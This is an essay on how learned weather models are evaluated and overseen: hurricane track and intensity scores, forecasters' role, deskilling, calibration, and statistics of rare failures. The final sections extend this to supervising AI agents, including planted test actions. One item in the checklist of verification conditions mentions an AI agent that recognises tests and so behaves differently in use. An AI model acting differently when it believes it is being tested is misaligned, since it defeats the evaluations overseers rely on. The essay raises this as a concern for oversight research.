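NOAA took Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a learned weather model, and trained it further, partly on NOAA's own analyses. Two demonstration versions, one producing a single forecast and the other an ensemble, started running in May 2025, according to NOAA's change log. The operational family of models followed on 17 December.

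The final evaluation was fairly short. In October 2025 Wang and colleagues summarised the results so far and said a more comprehensive review would take place "in a few weeks". That left at most eleven weeks for the review and the decision to launch. NOAA's evaluation of version 16 of its physics-based global model took up August and September 2020 and drew on about a year and a half of forecasts for past dates, according to NOAA's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)*. The learned models' evaluation may have been just as thorough, because running them on past dates takes so little compute, but it drew on far less live experience than ECMWF had with AIFS.

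Outsiders could see some of the evidence before the launch. Wang and colleagues referred readers to two public technical notes with detailed results. Only people with a NOAA email address can directly open the evaluation group's past presentations, though others can ask for them. The National Weather Service added public pages that plot the new models' performance against observations and analyses on 17 June 2026, six months after the launch (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026). Shi (2026) used the same verification system and reports that AIGFS forecast large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than the physics-based model. NOAA upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1 on 27 July, less than six weeks after the pages appeared.

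### What parallel running can and cannot catch

Running a new model on live inputs shows whether it can handle gaps in the data and finish in time. Tests on past weather usually start from a complete archive, but in daily service some observations arrive late or not at all, and the forecast has to start on time anyway. The model also has to fit into a crowded schedule. In 2018, ECMWF's daily forecasts used about 85% of the available processors on one of its two computer clusters at the busiest time, and many jobs could not begin until others had finished.

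Parallel running also tests software outside ECMWF. National weather services and companies feed the forecasts into their own programs, which can fail if a file changes its name or moves to a different data stream. Both changes happened in the May 2026 upgrade. ECMWF asked users to try the new files and mark each of their data feeds "Ready to Migrate". In a webinar for users, Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, warned that those who did not test might find files missing on the day of the upgrade. Forecast scores would not reveal this kind of failure, which could leave a flood forecaster without a forecast because their program can't read the new rainfall file.

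In the rehearsal, users could check that their programs read the test files, but not that files would arrive on time. ECMWF sent the test files in the gaps between its operational deliveries, so they could reach users up to two days late.

A few weeks is also too short to measure small changes in skill. Buizza and colleagues write that confirming a typical change of about 0.5% in a medium-range score can take six months of forecasts. Because the uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts, four weeks is enough to confirm only changes about two and a half times as large, or roughly 1.3%. A learned model that beats a physics-based one by 10% would show up in that time, but most upgrades make smaller differences, which ECMWF has to measure on past weather.

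Rare faults are harder still. If a fault shows itself at random about once a year, the chance of seeing it at least once in a parallel run of *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*)

which is about 7% for four weeks and 22% for three months. A seasonal fault may have no chance of appearing at all. The four weeks before version 2 of AIFS went live fell outside the Atlantic hurricane season, and so did the three months on its scorecard. ECMWF can add cases by running a new model on past storms, but for a learned model the storms must come from years outside its training.

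A short run will also miss slow decline, which only continued scoring after the launch can detect. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found that learned models led the IFS by about a third of a day, and that this lead tended to shrink unless developers retrained the models on more recent analyses.

### The hurricanes that AIFS made too weak

In 2025 AIFS was excellent at forecasting a hurricane's track (where the storm will go) but poor at forecasting its intensity (how strong its winds will be). NOAA's charts for the Atlantic and Pacific, published in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), show smaller track errors for AIFS than for the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history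 of past storms. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's intensity errors worldwide were generally larger than those of the IFS because AIFS made storms too weak.

Part of the explanation is that AIFS's grid points are about 30 km apart, too far to represent the compact core where a hurricane's strongest winds blow. Training on squared error also smooths out extremes. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) identified a third cause in the last round of training, which covers forecasts up to three days ahead and so encourages more smoothing.

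To test this, they trained three similar models and compared their forecasts of storms from 2022 to 2024. They also left a year out of the final training to have more storms to test on.

- The model with only the first round of training had track errors similar to those of the IFS and made storms much too weak.
- The model with the full AIFS training had much better tracks but still made storms far too weak.
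- The model whose final training went only six hours ahead kept most of the improvement in tracks. It forecast central pressure, a measure of a storm's strength, about as well as the IFS, and better beyond 36 hours.

Forecasts of Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, illustrate the differences. Storms with lower central pressure are usually stronger. Four days ahead, the model with six-hour training forecast a central pressure of 946 hPa, the IFS 959 hPa and the model with full training 971 hPa. The observed pressure was 944 hPa.

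The three-day training weakened the hurricanes in AIFS's forecasts, but ECMWF could not just drop it, because the model's general scores get worse without it.

ECMWF certainly knew the general problem before the launch. Learned models had underestimated the strongest winds of Storm Ciarán in 2023, and Pinnington and colleagues acknowledged in their article on the launch that AIFS was still weak on small-scale extremes. The experimental version had also run through the whole 2024 hurricane season, so ECMWF could have measured the intensity error from live forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues found that the launched version handled tropical cyclones much as its predecessor had, with slightly better tracks. The detailed measurements for the 2025 season came later, but the weakness should not have surprised anyone at ECMWF.

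The evidence for NOAA is more direct. Two months before AIGFS launched, Wang and colleagues wrote that its intensity forecasts were "somewhat degraded" compared with the physics-based model's, and NOAA repeated this in the launch announcement. In its change log, however, NOAA describes the forecasts as comparable after two changes to the training. The first two accounts are probably more reliable, since they acknowledge a weakness in a product that NOAA was promoting.

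Launching with a known weakness was reasonable because neither service was replacing its physics-based model. A replacement has to be good enough for every important use of the old model, while an addition only has to help with some uses, provided that people know where it fails. AIFS offered better tracks, and a study led by Sharan Majumdar at the University of Miami (2026) found that it can also usefully complement the IFS in forecasting Atlantic tropical cyclones several days before they form. US forecasters did not lose a good source of intensity forecasts either. The physics-based global models were also among the weakest for intensity in 2025, and forecasters had specialised hurricane models that represent the storm's core in much finer detail.

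This arrangement protects only people who use more than one model. Someone who downloads only AIFS forecasts will see hurricanes that are too weak, and may not know it unless they have read ECMWF's list of known issues. Pooling the models helps only partly. NOAA's combined ensemble forecasts hurricane tracks better than its physics-based ensemble does, but intensity worse, because half of its members come from the learned model. Users do best if they can take the track from one model and the intensity from another. AIFS and the IFS also start from the same analysis, so running them side by side does not protect against errors in it.

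In August 2026 ECMWF and the University of Cambridge presented a correction for AIFS's intensity forecasts. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, left AIFS unchanged and trained a second learned system, which uses AIFS's forecast of the storm and the surrounding air to predict the error in intensity. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. Without the correction, AIFS forecast winds that were on average almost 29 knots too weak, enough to make a Category 3 hurricane of 100 knots look like a Category 1. With it, the forecast winds were about 2 knots too weak on average.

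The typical size of the error fell by about two-thirds, to 11 knots. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, which give people the least time to prepare, it fell from around 70 knots to 23. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the corrected forecasts were about as good as the National Hurricane Center's.

These results come from a single season, and the correction was still a prototype when Maier-Gerber and colleagues published them. They planned to build a real-time version, stress-test it and evaluate it with specialist forecasters in ECMWF's member states.

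## What do human experts add when the model is more accurate?

Weather services have forecasters review model output before a forecast goes to the public, partly because the forecasters have usually been more accurate than the models. That is no longer reliably true for hurricane tracks. The best evidence comes from the US National Hurricane Center in Miami, which scores its forecasters against the models every year and publishes the results.

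While a storm is active, a specialist at the Center issues an official forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. After the season, the Center compares these forecasts with its "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, when the Center issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic. The average track error was 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. At every lead time, the errors were smaller than the average of the previous five years, and they were 52% to 72% smaller than those of a baseline that ignores the current state of the atmosphere.

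Yet a learned model did better over the first three days. Google DeepMind developed it with the Center, whose forecasters first used it in 2025, as an experiment. The table compares the average of the model's ensemble with the official forecast on the same occasions.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
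| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

*Average track error in 2025, in nautical miles*

The model's error in the Atlantic at 72 hours was 18% smaller than the Center's, so Cangialosi and colleagues understate the difference when they write that the model "slightly outperformed" the Center from 12 to 72 hours. At five days, the forecasters were slightly more accurate in the Atlantic, but the model outperformed them by 22% in the eastern Pacific.

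The samples are small. The Atlantic comparison includes 193 forecasts at 12 hours and 59 at five days, many of them for the same few storms. Picking the best of a dozen models and blends after the season also creates a selection effect, because the one picked will tend to have been lucky.

The 2026 season makes luck a less likely explanation. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors, and at five days it beat the official forecast by as much as 30%. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October. These figures are preliminary. The Center released its 2025 report on 30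 March 2026, so final figures for 2026 will probably appear next spring. They will add little about the Atlantic, because it had ten named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

The forecasters had the model's output when they made their own forecasts, so these results do not compare people working alone with a machine. The Center scores each model in a form that is available before the official deadline. Its Atlantic forecasters would have had smaller track errors in 2025 if they had copied DeepMind's track for the first three days of each forecast. They could not have known this when the season began, because the model had no live record, but that explanation becomes weaker with each season in which the model is more accurate.

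### The Center's reply

Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science officer, gave "a resounding 'no'" to the question of whether models could replace human forecasters in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He argued partly that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the track errors for 2025 contradict this. The Center has stronger arguments about how steady the forecasts are, how well they handle storms that strengthen suddenly, and how people use them.

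A model's forecast can swing from one run to the next, and an evacuation is hard to reverse, so forecasters move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. The Center calls this consistency, but Murphy used that word for something else, so "steadiness" is clearer. From 2023 to 2025, the Center's four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts were steadier than those of the five models and blends that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with, which did not include DeepMind's model.

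Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in September 2026, allows one comparison between DeepMind's model and the official forecast. Local 10 reports that the model had by far the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted erratically at first, while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. One storm can't establish much, and these two findings favor different forecasts.

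Steadiness can cost accuracy, but it need not cost much. Suppose that yesterday's model run has a typical error of 100 miles for a given hour and today's has 90, with a correlation of *r* between the two errors. A forecaster who gives weight *w* to the older run has a mean squared error of

100²*w*² + 90²(1 − *w*)² + 2 × 100 × 90 × *r* *w*(1 − *w*)

If *r* is 0.8, going only halfway towards the new run (*w* = 0.5) gives a typical error of 90.1 miles, so the steadier forecast is almost as accurate. If *r* is 0.9, going halfway gives 92.6 miles. In the first case a good part of each jump is noise, while in the second the whole jump is new information. A forecaster who can tell which is which adds something useful, but a computer could apply the rule of always going halfway.

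Learned models can be less jumpy than physics-based ones. In *Webinar 2*, a training session for forecasters, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) showed that ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, was about 15% less jumpy than its physics-based model in forecasting large-scale pressure patterns, and that an ensemble average was even steadier.

The second part of the reply concerns rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The Center's best example is Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the Center forecast that it would reach Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane. It arrived as a Category 5, which the Center had forecast nearly three days ahead. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors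 than every model's up to four days ahead.

The forecasters' success extended beyond Melissa. For Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues scored forecasts by dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and the official forecasts scored higher than the models available at the time. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model, though, and in the eastern Pacific some models and blends had smaller errors than the official forecasts in such cases when predicting more than 36 hours ahead. The Center's forecasters also told Freedman, in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that DeepMind's model had helped them predict rapid changes in intensity.

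Across all storms in 2025, the official intensity forecasts and DeepMind's were within 1.5 knots of each other in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were better at every lead time, by up to 2.7 knots. So forecasters who had the model and everything else at least matched the model alone on intensity, but not on track.

Human experts also turn a predicted track and wind speed into a warning that tells people whether the sea will flood their street. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that his staff translate the forecast "into the hazard space". Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, shows that forecasters can do this before their own track is right. Two days before landfall, the official track still lay west of DeepMind's, as EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as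 AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) recounts. The forecasters issued coastal watches that morning anyway, because some of the guidance showed a stronger, faster storm on the eastern side. DeepMind's model proved the best guide to where and when the storm would come ashore, according to an analysis that Lowry reports from HurriLab, the company Hogsett founded after leaving the Center.

### Correcting, noticing and answering

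"Oversight" can mean correcting the model's output, recognizing when the model is outside its competence, or taking responsibility for the resulting decision. An expert can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, and the hurricane results have different implications for each.

The case for having forecasters correct models is weakening. They still improve on most individual models, and on intensity they do about as well as the best. But when they departed from DeepMind's track forecasts, they made them worse on average. Software can also do much of the correcting. The Center uses an automatic blend called HCCA, which weights several models by their past performance and adjusts for their biases. In the 2026 figures up to early September, HCCA had the best intensity forecasts, ahead of both DeepMind and the Center.

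Noticing that a model has gone wrong is a different skill, and average errors barely measure it. Suppose the model is badly wrong in ten of 100 forecasts, and forecasters move its predicted storm track 100 miles closer to the truth each time. In the other 90, their changes make the track 12 miles worse. Their average error is then almost a mile larger than the model's, although they have prevented the ten worst failures. Someone deciding whether to keep the forecasters would want to know about those ten, but a table of averages would show only that the forecasters were less accurate than the model.

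Little direct evidence shows that forecasters can do this. They know about persistent weaknesses, such as AIFS underestimating hurricane strength, because these show up in past scores. ECMWF also teaches forecasters what to look out for, including smoothing and physical inconsistency, which Plumridge and Haiden covered in their session.

Forecasters find it harder to recognise a new failure on the day it happens, but disagreement between models is one clue. In September 2025, the models disagreed about where Tropical Storm Imelda would go, with Hurricane Humberto close by. The forecasters saw that the guidance was unreliable. Instead of guessing, the Center sent an aircraft around both systems on the same flight, which it had never done before, to collect more data for the models. Reinhart does not say how much the forecasts improved as a result.

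When one model is confident and wrong, there may be no such clue. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who used to advise the Center, told Meszaros that meteorologists don't know why DeepMind's model gets a forecast right or wrong. During Isaias, the forecasters seem to have been wrong not to follow it all the way east. During Melissa, their intensity forecasts beat every model, so their judgment must have improved on the guidance. To find out which is typical, the Center would have to record each deliberate departure from the best model, with the reason, and score those cases separately. This would take little effort and would be more useful to other fields than another season of averages.

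A forecaster can answer for a decision without being more accurate than the model. Somebody has to decide when to issue a hurricane warning, accept that a false alarm will cost people money, and explain the choice afterwards. The Center also answers for its forecasts as an institution. Under a US law on government performance, its 2025 target for average 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 52 nautical miles. It reported that it missed this target, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles, and missed its intensity target by more. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) presents the model as able to give an extra day of warning, but the company does not issue the warning or answer to the public for it.

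Track errors can't settle whether a person should answer for the forecast, because that depends on who owes an explanation to whom. But they do make it harder for forecasters to use their own judgment. A forecaster who overrules a model with a better record will have to justify that if it goes badly, while one who follows the model has an excuse. If every forecaster follows the model for this reason, a person will still sign the forecast but will no longer decide what goes in it.

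### Depending on the guidance

Meteorologists have worried for half a century that forecasters who rely on computers will stop using their own skills. Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services in the western region of the US National Weather Service, gave the best-known warning in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977). Computer guidance had become good enough that a forecaster could accept it, put it into words and go home without using any meteorology. Snellman called this habit "meteorological cancer". He knew the guidance had improved forecasts, but he feared that forecasters who stopped analysing the weather themselves would be unable to help when the computer was wrong.

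The Center's record suggests that its forecasters avoided this for a long time. From 2023 to 2025, their Atlantic track forecasts had about as much skill as the best blends of models, and about 5% more than the best individual model with a record for all three years. But these forecasters are specialists who concentrate on a few storms, and they may not be typical of other forecasters.

The National Hurricane Center's forecasts are now sometimes very close to DeepMind's. In August 2026 the center described its new track for Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm, as "closest to the Google DeepMind ensemble mean". An earlier discussion of the same storm placed the track very close to both DeepMind's and HCCA's. This is not what Snellman described, because the forecaster gave a physical reason for the later change: winds nearer the surface would steer the storm as it decayed. Following a better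 model is also right most of the time. But as the two sets of forecasts converge, their scores will too, and no one will be able to tell from the scores whether the forecaster would have caught a mistake.

Medicine has a more direct measurement of what happens when experts lose their aid. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres were in a trial where the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI, so doctors who had begun using it still did many examinations without it. The study compares these with examinations from the three months before AI arrived.

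The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

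Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors used to AI may become less focused and motivated when they work without it.

That may be right, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the same winter. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seeing different patients. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet in the last row of the table, doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the help from AI, or something else lowered detection both with and without it. Within the later period,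 the gap between examinations with and without AI is 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The study covers only a few months and a group of veterans, so it doesn't show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear, or what would happen to trainees who had never worked without AI. It is best read as a warning sign and a reason to measure unaided performance before and after such a system is introduced.

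Weather services have no equivalent measurement. Forecasters work with guidance every day, so nobody sees how they would do without it. A service could ask them to write a forecast from the observations alone before opening the guidance, then score both that forecast and their final one. No modern service would issue the unaided forecast, but its score would help show whether forecasters still understand the weather well enough to question a model.

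### Knowing how far to trust a model

An overseer needs to know how accurate the model is and how reliable their own doubts about it are. Weather forecasters have an unusually strong record of judging their own uncertainty. US forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) examined four years of these forecasts from Chicago and found them very well calibrated.

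Physicians did far worse in a study that people often compare with it. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) had doctors at a walk-in clinic estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, then compared the estimates with chest X-rays. When doctors put the chance above 80%, their highest range, fewer than a quarter of the patients had pneumonia. The doctors could tell which symptoms mattered more, so in the terms of Murphy's decomposition their estimates had some resolution, but very poor reliability.

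The comparison is not quite fair to the doctors. Rain is common in Chicago, while pneumonia was rare among these patients, and people tend to overestimate rare risks. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering a needless X-ray, so a doctor might deliberately give a higher probability. The forecasters had statistical guidance to start from, and practised giving probabilities every day. That daily practice is the main explanation, because forecasters see whether it rained whatever they predicted. A doctor ordinarily X-rays only the patients who seem ill, and so never learns how many of the others had pneumonia.

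The Hurricane Center's forecasts suggest that calibration depends on the task as much as on the forecaster. Its specialists estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025 they made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic and 721 for the eastern Pacific. Their probabilities for the next two days were generally well calibrated. The same specialists' seven-day probabilities were too low across much of the range in the Pacific, and at the lower probabilities in the Atlantic. The Center had issued seven-day forecasts only since 2023, when it extended the outlook from five days.

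Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out a general account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They came from opposite camps. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions at speed. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

1. The environment is regular enough that the cues an expert can observe are reliably linked to what happens next. It may still be uncertain, as poker is.
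2. The expert has had long practice in that environment, with prompt and clear feedback.

They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people can feel just as sure of a judgement they have never had the chance to test.

Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions. Judging a learned model meets them less well, even for the same forecaster. The atmosphere obeys the same laws each year, but Lowry told Meszaros that developers update learned models within months or even weeks. Each update may remove a fault that forecasters had learned to allow for, or add one they have not seen before. Feedback on rare failures is also scarce, even when it comes quickly, and a forecaster who sees a model fail badly twice in a season has only two cases to learn from.

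People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing software or handling accounts, are often in an even weaker position. They do get quick feedback on some decisions. A supervisor who approves a change to a program and sees its tests fail ten minutes later can learn to recognize bad changes. But a change that opens a security hole may cause no trouble for a year, and even then nobody may trace it back to the approval. If the supervisor blocks an action, they usually can't find out whether it would have done harm.

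Seriously harmful actions may also be too rare for supervisors to learn to recognise them. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and a supervisor reviews 100 a day. They will meet a harmful one about once every 100 working days, possibly after the developer has replaced the model. In the meantime they will have approved thousands of harmless actions and may well feel experienced, although their experience is mostly in recognising harmless actions.

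Organisations can supply some of the missing feedback. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and immediately tell the screener whether they caught one. A company could plant harmful actions among the ones its supervisors review and score the supervisors in the same way. This would keep them alert and measure how often they notice harmful actions, at least for the kinds of harm the company had thought to plant.

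## Which features of weather make its forecasts easy to check?

Routine scoring depends on several features of daily weather that meteorologists seldom need to mention because they can take them for granted. Other fields can't, so anyone who wants to borrow the weather services' methods has to check these conditions one at a time:

1. The outcome arrives within days. A service can score Thursday's forecast on Friday, while the same model is still in use. If the answer took ten years, it would describe a model that nobody used any more.
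2. Somebody observes the outcome for nearly every forecast. Instruments record the temperature whether or not anyone forecast a heatwave. When people check only some outcomes, the way they choose them can bias the score, as when doctors X-ray only the patients who seem ill.
3. The measurement is largely independent of the forecaster. A thermometer gives the same reading whatever the forecast was. A developer who could decide what counted as a hot day could improve the score without improving the model.
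4. The atmosphere does not react to the forecast. Forecasting rain makes rain neither more nor less likely, whereas a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the very thing that the model predicted.
5. Cases are many and varied. Forecasts cover deserts, monsoons and polar nights every day of the year, so the record shows where a model does well and where it does badly.
6. A good baseline exists. Without the long-term average or an older model for comparison, nobody could tell a good model from an easy task.
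7. A single error is usually survivable. A service can let a new model make mistakes in live conditions and learn from them. If one mistake could bring down an aircraft, most of the evidence would have to come first.
8. The system cannot tell a test from real use. A weather model receives the same kinds of numbers in a parallel run as in daily operation, and nothing in them shows whether anyone will rely on the output. Its behaviour in tests is therefore a fair guide to its behaviour in use, which may not be true of an AI agent that recognises tests.

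### How much does a clean record prove?

Nearly every weather forecast is slightly wrong, so each one helps a weather service estimate the model's typical error. For example, a forecast of 18°C on a day that reaches 20°C adds an error of 2°C to the record. For rare and serious failures, the record contains only a count of cases without one until the first failure happens.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing badly in each of *n* independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

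(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons with more than 30 cases who had not yet seen a particular complication. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

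A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above 3%. With no deaths in 1,000, the surgeon can rule out a rate above 0.3%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million cases without a failure, and showing that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures would take three billion.

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but developers keep changing their models. AIFS had three versions in daily use between February 2025 and May 2026. The second ran for about nine months before ECMWF replaced it. If each of those roughly 270 days counted as an independent case, a record with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1.1% a day, or four days a year.

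### Why do millions of comparisons amount to so few cases?

The assumption that forecast errors are independent is harder to defend. A global forecast on a standard grid, with points about 28 km apart at the equator, allows about a million comparisons for one quantity at one moment. But if the model puts a storm too far north, that one mistake will make the forecast wrong at thousands of neighbouring points.

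The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would tell you as much as the correlated ones you have. For an average over *m* places, it is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors at two places. If *ρ* is only 0.1, then 1,000 places are worth about ten independent ones. A million places are also worth about ten, so a finer grid adds almost nothing.

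Successive days are correlated too, because a weather pattern that is hard to forecast on Monday is often still there on Tuesday. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a paper on learned models for long-range forecasting, uses a common correction when comparing two models:

*N*(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasts and *r* is the correlation between the difference in the models' scores on one forecast and the difference on the next. Two forecasts a day give 730 a year. These are equivalent to 243 independent forecasts if *r* is 0.5, and to 38 if *r* is 0.9.

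*GraphCast* (2022) applies a similar correction when comparing Google DeepMind's learned model with ECMWF's physics-based one. The 730 forecasts were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the quantity being forecast and how far ahead. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) reports a later test in which 244 forecasts were equivalent to between 90 and 215 independent ones.

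Those figures apply to average scores, and the effective sample size for a count of rare failures could be different. Counting every grid point as an independent test would still overstate the evidence, though. Someone who applied the 3/*n* rule to a million grid points without a failure would conclude from a single day's weather that the failure rate was below three in a million.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

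Forecasts of ordinary weather can be checked against many varied cases, but there are few cases of the extremes that people most need to know about. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested learned models on weather outside the range of their training data. It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point on land went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

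Across all weather in 2020, most of the learned models beat ECMWF's physics-based model, but on record-breaking weather the physics-based model beat all of them at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. The learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing several of them would give a forecaster less warning than one might hope.

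The number of records makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A heatwave the size of France covers roughly 1,000 grid points, and if it breaks the afternoon record at each of them on five days, it produces 5,000 records. Thirty-three such heatwaves would account for every heat record in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that records at neighbouring points may come from the same event. They got the same ranking when they kept only the largest record at each point in each month, which reduces repetition across successive days but not across neighbouring points. They also found the same pattern in 2018.

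A more serious difficulty is that they scored the size of the errors only where a record occurred. A model that forecast records every day would do well on such a test, because nobody would count its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added other checks, including one that did count false alarms, and the physics-based model still came out ahead. But six months later Zhang was among the researchers who showed how far the ranking depends on the score. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three learned models with the physics-based one on the records of 2022. The results for heat were:

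| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

*Heat records over land, from forecasts one to ten days ahead*

The physics-based model caught more records than the learned models but raised many more false alarms. It did better when Biegert and colleagues looked only at records that occurred. It did worse than every learned model at longer lead times on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. G. K. Gilbert and C. S. Peirce differed over Finley's tornado forecasts in much the same way. More data won't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much a false alarm harms the people who receive it.

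All these learned models issue a single forecast, and training on squared error pulls such a forecast towards the average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared newer learned models that produce an ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On record heat three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 0.24 relative to the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble closed that gap, but raised its skill only to 0.14.

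So the April result holds for the models and scores that Zhang and colleagues used, but it does not show that learned models in general fail on record heat. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, in one year, and did not test cold separately or wind at all. Even with years of public data, specialists disagreed about which kind of model handles extremes better, and in most fields the data would be much poorer.

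Extreme weather also weakens the condition that errors are survivable. The heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021 killed more than 1,400 people and beat Canada's temperature record by 4.6°C. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) found that near Vancouver, Seattle and Portland the errors of every model tested, learned or physics-based, reached at least twice the usual size for a ten-day forecast. Forecasts made closer to the event were better, and these errors may not have caused any deaths. But a service that missed such a heatwave the day before could not treat the error as just another test result.

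### Storms stronger than any in the training data

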